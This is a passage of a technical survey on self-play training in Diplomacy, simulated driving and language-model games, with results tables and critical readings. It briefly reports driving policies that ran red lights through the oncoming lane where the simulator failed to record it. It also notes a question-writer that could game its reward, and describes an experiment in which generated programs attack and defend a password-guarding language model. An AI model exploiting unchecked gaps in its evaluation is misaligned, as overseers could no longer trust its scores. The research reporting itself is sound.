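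Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. An attacker trained only against DORA still won 90.5% of its games, another case of superhuman average strength with a serious weakness. The results were different in the seven-player game, where a player as good as the other six would score 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, searches one move ahead with networks trained on human games.

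| One player | Six others | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | A second run of DORA | 7.5% |
| The second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

The first row does not show that DORA is vastly stronger than SearchBot. If it were, it should also have scored far above 14.3% against six SearchBots, but it scored less. The two runs of DORA are the clearest evidence that the agents had learned incompatible conventions. Both runs used the same method, yet each did badly when it played alone against copies of the other.

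The same team's remedy was to keep the agent close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(π, τ),

where π is the agent's policy and τ is a policy that imitates people. The KL penalty works like the magnet in Stratego training, with human habits as the reference. In Stratego the penalty mainly stops the policy from cycling and shrinks over time. In Diplomacy it selects an equilibrium that people can join, so it stays in place throughout training.

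For fixed action values Q, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B is worth 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B 15% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, 94%. Diplodocus assumes each player's λ is drawn from a range of values, but it chooses its own moves with a very low λ. It therefore expects fairly human play from others and looks for a strong reply.

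The team tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six people who didn't know which player it was:

| Agent | Average score, with one standard error | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to imitated people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the penalties used in training. DORA scored close to an even share against people, so its conventions made it mediocre rather than hopeless. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than the best-response agent. The difference between those two agents is much clearer in games among programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and the best-response agent scored 18%. Another agent, which started from human games but then trained without a penalty, scored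 only 15%. Its play drifted away from people's during training, so starting from human games isn't enough by itself.

### Cars that learned from each other

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained cars in a simulator called Gigaflow without any recorded human driving, although driving would seem to need human data even more than Diplomacy does, since a car must share the road with strangers. One network controlled up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians at a time, for a total of 1.6 billion km. Without further training, it beat the best specialised programs on three outside benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax). On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault.

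The team's most striking figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the same driver, all set to put safety first. It is therefore a self-play score, like the 24 points in Hanabi, and is not evidence of how the system drives among strangers. The benchmarks do provide unfamiliar traffic, but simple rules control most of the other cars. In Waymax, those cars follow the paths of real drivers at speeds set by a formula. None of the tests took place on a real road.

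Several features of the training probably helped the policy transfer. Gigaflow gave every driver random reward weights, so some were cautious, others ran red lights and a few drove against traffic. The policy received each car's own settings but not those of other cars, so it had to cope with many kinds of driver, much like the cook trained with 96 partners. Cars can also detect each other's position and speed, so avoiding a crash rarely depends on conventions shared only by cars that trained together.

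The designers also supplied every car with many of the conventions. The maps contained lanes, and the rewards favoured following them and penalised running red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine separately tuned terms. They warn that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

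An attempt to reuse the approach in Estonia partly supports this explanation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a map of the city of Tartu. The policies scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's main test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. One avoided collisions about as well as Gigaflow, but both often broke traffic rules. Neither had any reward for stopping at stop signs, and in 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, no other car mattered. Some cars also got past red lights by using the oncoming lane, where the simulator didn't register the violation.

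Avoiding crashes thus transferred better than obeying rules that the reward left out or enforced badly. But rewards can't explain the whole gap. Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow treated red lights in much the same way, yet it rarely ran them. Their networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

Cornelisse and colleagues replaced the tuned rewards with +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They added a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates 30 minutes of human driving. They then tested the car among copies of itself and among replays of real traffic:

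| Training | Collisions among copies | Success in human traffic | At-fault collisions in human traffic | Off-road in human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| With 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The human data cut at-fault collisions in human traffic by two-thirds, but the car left the road more often, so its overall success rate there hardly changed. Even plain self-play did fairly well, perhaps because each scenario took its roads, starting positions and destinations from real traffic, which rules out many strange ways to drive. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, so the test doesn't cover how two drivers negotiate a narrow gap. *SPACeR* (2025) also keeps self-play close to human driving, but uses a large traffic model to reward human-like behaviour.

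### Standard tests with strangers

Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, is a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar co-players. In one game, everyone can gather apples, but they grow only if some players spend time cleaning a river. A research team can train its agents on a game by any method. In the test, those agents play alongside agents the team has never trained with, and only the rewards of the team's own agents count.

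The newcomers may be a minority or a majority of the group. DORA's results show why a test needs both cases. Six DORAs easily dealt with one stranger, but one DORA struggled among six strangers. An agent that relies on others to clean the river might do well among helpful strangers and starve among selfish ones. A Melting Pot score still depends on which strangers DeepMind chose to include.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) sets a similar problem for language models that write programs to play Hanabi and Yokai, another cooperative card game. Cross-play is the explicit goal, as each coding agent is told that its program will play with independently written ones and should avoid private conventions. The agent can use self-play to find bugs, but it can't measure its cross-play score, which the researchers calculate only after many agents have finished. However, programs written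 separately by the same language model may share habits that a human partner wouldn't have, so a high score would be stronger evidence if the partners were people or programs written by different models.

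## Self-play in games with language models

A language model plays a game by reading a description of the position and writing its move as text. It can also write out its reasoning before it chooses a move. A pretrained model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it may know a game's rules and the usual advice before it first plays, whereas TD-Gammon started with random weights and had to find every tactic in its own games.

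Researchers often use self-play to improve a language model's skills outside the game. They hope that planning against an opponent in a game such as tic-tac-toe will make the model better at mathematics and science questions. Training for those subjects normally requires problems with known answers, which people have to write or check. In a game, the software determines the winner, and new games require only computing time.

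### SPIRAL, step by step

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. One model plays both sides:

1. The system picks a game and gives the model a description of the position and its role, first or second player.
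2. The model writes some reasoning and then a move. The software extracts the move and updates the game.
3. The model switches to the other role and replies, and so on until the game ends.
4. The winner's side gets +1 and the loser's −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
5. For each role, the system calculates an advantage, meaning how much better the result was than that role usually achieves in that game.
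6. Training raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in that role, reasoning included, in proportion to the advantage.

Step 5 uses a baseline b, a running average of the results R for one role in one game. After each game, SPIRAL calculates

new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R, and advantage = R − new b.

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has been averaging +0.4 and the second player −0.4:

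| Outcome | R | New baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.43 | +0.57 |
| First player loses | −1 | +0.33 | −1.33 |
| Second player wins | +1 | −0.33 | +1.33 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.43 | −0.57 |

Moving first helps, so a win as first player earns less credit. A single baseline for both roles would stay near 0 because the two players' results always cancel. Training would then reinforce whatever the model wrote as first player and discourage whatever it wrote as second player, regardless of quality.

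When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The researchers call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to unstable updates.

### What the games did for reasoning scores

Each run took 400 training steps, or about 25 hours on eight H100s for the smallest model. Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are the average scores:

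| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation every time. But only base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, made large gains, of 8 to 10.5 points. The two models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

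A base model may fail a test because it doesn't answer in the required form, and practice at almost any task with a strict format could fix that. The game results suggest that such format failures matter. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a random player won 24.5%. Over six games, the SPIRAL model averaged 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training averaged 57.6%.

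Liu and colleagues argue that specific reasoning habits carry over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These habits became more common as test scores rose, which fits their argument, but reinforcement learning on other tasks might also make a model more methodical.

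*Stratagem* (2026) is less optimistic about plain self-play. It argues that rewarding only the final result teaches tricks specific to one game, and proposes giving more weight to games in which the model's reasoning would also apply elsewhere. The reward then depends on a person's or another model's judgment of which reasoning is general, as well as on the result of the game.

### Fixed opponents

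Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against a random player failed, and training against Mistral or Gemini models helped at first but then levelled off, with smaller gains in reasoning than self-play. They report these win rates:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Trained by self-play, playing its own version from 16 steps earlier |
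|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They read the middle column as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's habits, but a model that was simply getting better would also win more often, so the win rates can't show this. The right column shows only the usual even score against a near-copy. The evidence for self-play here comes from the reasoning tests.

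Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found clearer signs of overfitting. When their tic-tac-toe model trained against a fixed expert instead of through self-play, its score as first player in tic-tac-toe was 88 rather than 75. But it did worse at games it hadn't trained on, scoring 20 rather than 31 as first player in Connect Four and 35 rather than 50 in a small version of Hanabi. A Kuhn poker model trained against a fixed expert scored 0 in all five other games, including the cooperative ones, so it may have lost the ability to write a valid move in them.

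### Adding a cooperative game

MARSHAL's main model started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained in reasoning, and learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and this small version of Hanabi together. SPIRAL gives every move in a game the same credit, based on the final result, whereas MARSHAL credits each turn with the total reward from that turn onwards, minus the average for that role. In Hanabi, where each correctly played card earns a point, a hint therefore gets credit for cards played after it but not for those played before it. Like SPIRAL, MARSHAL keeps the roles separate, but Yuan and colleagues found that this made little difference in Hanabi, where both players typically get similar results.

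They tested the models alone and inside two systems that combine several copies of a language model. In MAD, the copies debate an answer, and in AutoGen they work on it together. The table gives averages over seven tests:

| Model | Alone | In debate (MAD) | Working together (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no game training | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| MARSHAL, tic-tac-toe only | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
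| MARSHAL, Kuhn poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, Hanabi only | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Models given MARSHAL's mixed training did slightly worse than SPIRAL's models when working alone and better when working in groups. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for teamwork. The debate scores fit this conclusion, but the teamwork scores don't, because the model trained on poker, a competitive game, got the same teamwork score as the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative one.

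Some of the gains also come from very few questions. MARSHAL's largest improvement, 10 points on the AIME mathematics contest in AutoGen, is three problems out of 30. SPIRAL's lead over the untrained model in the first column comes almost entirely from two tests. One is the AMC contest, where 10 points is four problems out of 40. The other is AQUA, a multiple-choice test on which the untrained model scored 40% alone but 81% in debate. The untrained model probably lost marks alone because of how it answered rather than a lack of algebra knowledge, and game training probably recovered some of them.

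### When one role writes the tasks

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, replaced the board game with a contest over questions. One model plays both a proposer, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them with a search engine:

1. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts about it.
2. It writes a question that should lead to that answer.
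3. The solver first tries the question without searching, using the documents the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. If it fails, the system throws the question out.
4. The solver then makes several attempts with the search engine but without those documents.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail.

Without the check in step 3, the proposer could win by writing questions that have no correct answer. The unrelated documents prevent it from winning with questions that are easy to answer from the documents it found but impossible to answer without them. For example, after finding five biographies, it could otherwise ask who was born first.

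The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways and averaged its scores on seven outside question sets:

| Which role learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 41.5 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Both | 49.5 |

When the proposer was frozen, the solver's reward quickly rose to nearly 0.9, but its scores on two outside question sets rose at first and then fell as it specialized in that proposer's questions. When both roles learned, the solver's reward rose and later dipped, but its outside scores kept improving because the questions were getting harder. Choosing between the runs by reward alone would therefore have favored the frozen proposer, even though the other run produced the better solver.

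The outside tests are much closer to the training here than in SPIRAL, since both consist of looking up facts, so the gains are weaker evidence of better general reasoning. The method still needs a supply of answers, which the team took from public training sets. As with SPIRAL, models with less prior training gained more: 26.4 points for the base version of the model, 8.0 for the instruction-tuned version, and about 2 for models already trained to search.

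### Strategies written as code

In Dharna, Lu and Clune's *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a language model writes programs that play the game. The model's weights stay fixed while the programs improve. The simplest version has one program for each side. The language model reads both programs and the result of their match, rewrites one program, then does the same for the other. Since each program is written to beat only the latest opponent, this version could run into the same cycles as plain self-play.

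Another version keeps an archive of programs. It represents each new program as a list of numbers and finds the most similar programs in the archive. If the language model judges the new program to be truly different, it joins the archive. Otherwise the new program replaces its nearest neighbour only if it performs better. A third version collects novel programs regardless of how well they play.

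Dharna and colleagues tried all three on Car Tag, a game in which a pursuer chases an evader. The simplest version and the archive version both found programs that beat strong human designs. The programs used tree search, reinforcement learning and hand-written rules. A language model can switch between these approaches in one step, whereas a neural network usually changes a little at a time. In a second game, one side wrote attacks to extract a password from a language model and the other wrote defences. The attackers got through six levels of defence, and the method could then fix the weaknesses they had exposed.

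A model trained on text about pursuit games might write a good program without any self-play. The team therefore included a baseline in which the model receives an earlier program but no match results. Any lead over this baseline has to come from the competition rather than the model's earlier training.

### Where the gains come from

For models like SPIRAL's, an improvement in reasoning could come from the game, from practice at reasoning of any kind, or from the way the tests measure the starting model. Two studies from autumn 2026 help distinguish these explanations.

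Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new two-player games. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the team rejected the game if the two versions ever disagreed about who won. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the written reasoning of a larger model, using equal amounts of text from different sources, and averaged its scores on 13 tests:

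| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| New games, moves without the reasoning | 28.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Mathematics, logic and tracking problems | 60.8 |
| New games | 62.5 |
| New games, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Training on text about SPIRAL's games improved the model almost exactly as much as training on text about ordinary problems. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on good reasoning, whatever its subject. The new games did slightly better on this model, but on Mistral-Nemo the ordinary problems did better by 5.8 points.

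Self-play added 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained in total, and between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models tested. These gains depended on a new way of calculating the baseline. Each of the 336 game variants comes up only a few times in a run, so a separate running average for each is unreliable. Li and colleagues instead combine the results of the same game in the current batch with a prediction from similar games. With SPIRAL's baseline, self-play on the new games made two of the four models slightly worse.

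The variety of games seems to matter. With the amount of training text held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. This is the study's best evidence that the games themselves contribute something.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) returned to tree search in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained MuZero-style programs on four board games by self-play, turned the searches into written explanations, and trained language models on these. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics tests. When a simple rule-based bot supplied the moves and explanations instead, the model still reached 33.9, so almost four-fifths of the gain did not require self-play. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve in mathematics with either source.

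The starting scores are also a problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same six tests to the same untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, and its scores averaged 32.4, compared with 24.1 in the later study by Molfetta and colleagues. This 8.3-point gap, presumably due to prompts and settings, is about two-thirds as large as the whole improvement that Molfetta and colleagues report. On one of the tests, MATH500, the untrained model scored 73.4 in SPIRAL and 56.4 in the later study, where the best training raised its score to 74.0, roughly where SPIRAL started.

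A cleaner experiment would start from a model that already answers in the right format. It would compare three reinforcement learning runs that use equal computation, one on self-play games, one on ordinary problems with checkable answers, and one on games whose results are replaced by coin flips. The researchers would fix the tests and prompts in advance and repeat the experiment on several families of models. GameSmith comes closest to this design, but its comparison with ordinary problems covers only the imitation stage, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on those problems would have added the same 2.4 points.

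### Tournaments between language models

Language models now also play each other in public. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025, starting with chess. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition against seven other models, according to Chessdom. The models received the position as text and had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal.

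*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* describes the exhibition as a knockout, in which one bad match can eliminate a strong player. The ranking is instead based on many matches between every pair of models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said each pair would play over a hundred, while Chessdom reports at least 40 per pair for the first chess ranking. If each match is a single game without draws, two standard errors of the Elo difference between two evenly matched models are about 115 points with 40 games and 70 with 100. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. As with any Elo scale, the ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool.

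Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to find the hidden werewolves among them, so a model's result depends on its teammates as well as its opponents. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* gives the models an "Equilibrium Rating" for this game, and the name suggests that the rating uses the game-theoretic methods described earlier. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on 22 January 2026, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that they also led the other rankings. The leaderboard also lists the average cost of a game, which matters here as the number of search visits does in Go.

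A language model can lose at chess because it chose a bad plan or because it lost track of a bishop and tried an illegal move. A rating doesn't distinguish the two. Molfetta and colleagues report legality separately from score in their tests on 15 unfamiliar board games. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base made legal moves 65% of the time. Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason at length, always made legal moves but still averaged only 51 points out of 100. The leading models of 2026 did not reach the top of the scale either.

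The same team also judged individual moves, using a MuZero-style program to value every legal option in the positions a model had faced. Gemini 3.1 Pro often won with moves that the program rated highly but wouldn't have chosen. Scoring models by how often they matched a strong program's choice would therefore have underrated Gemini.
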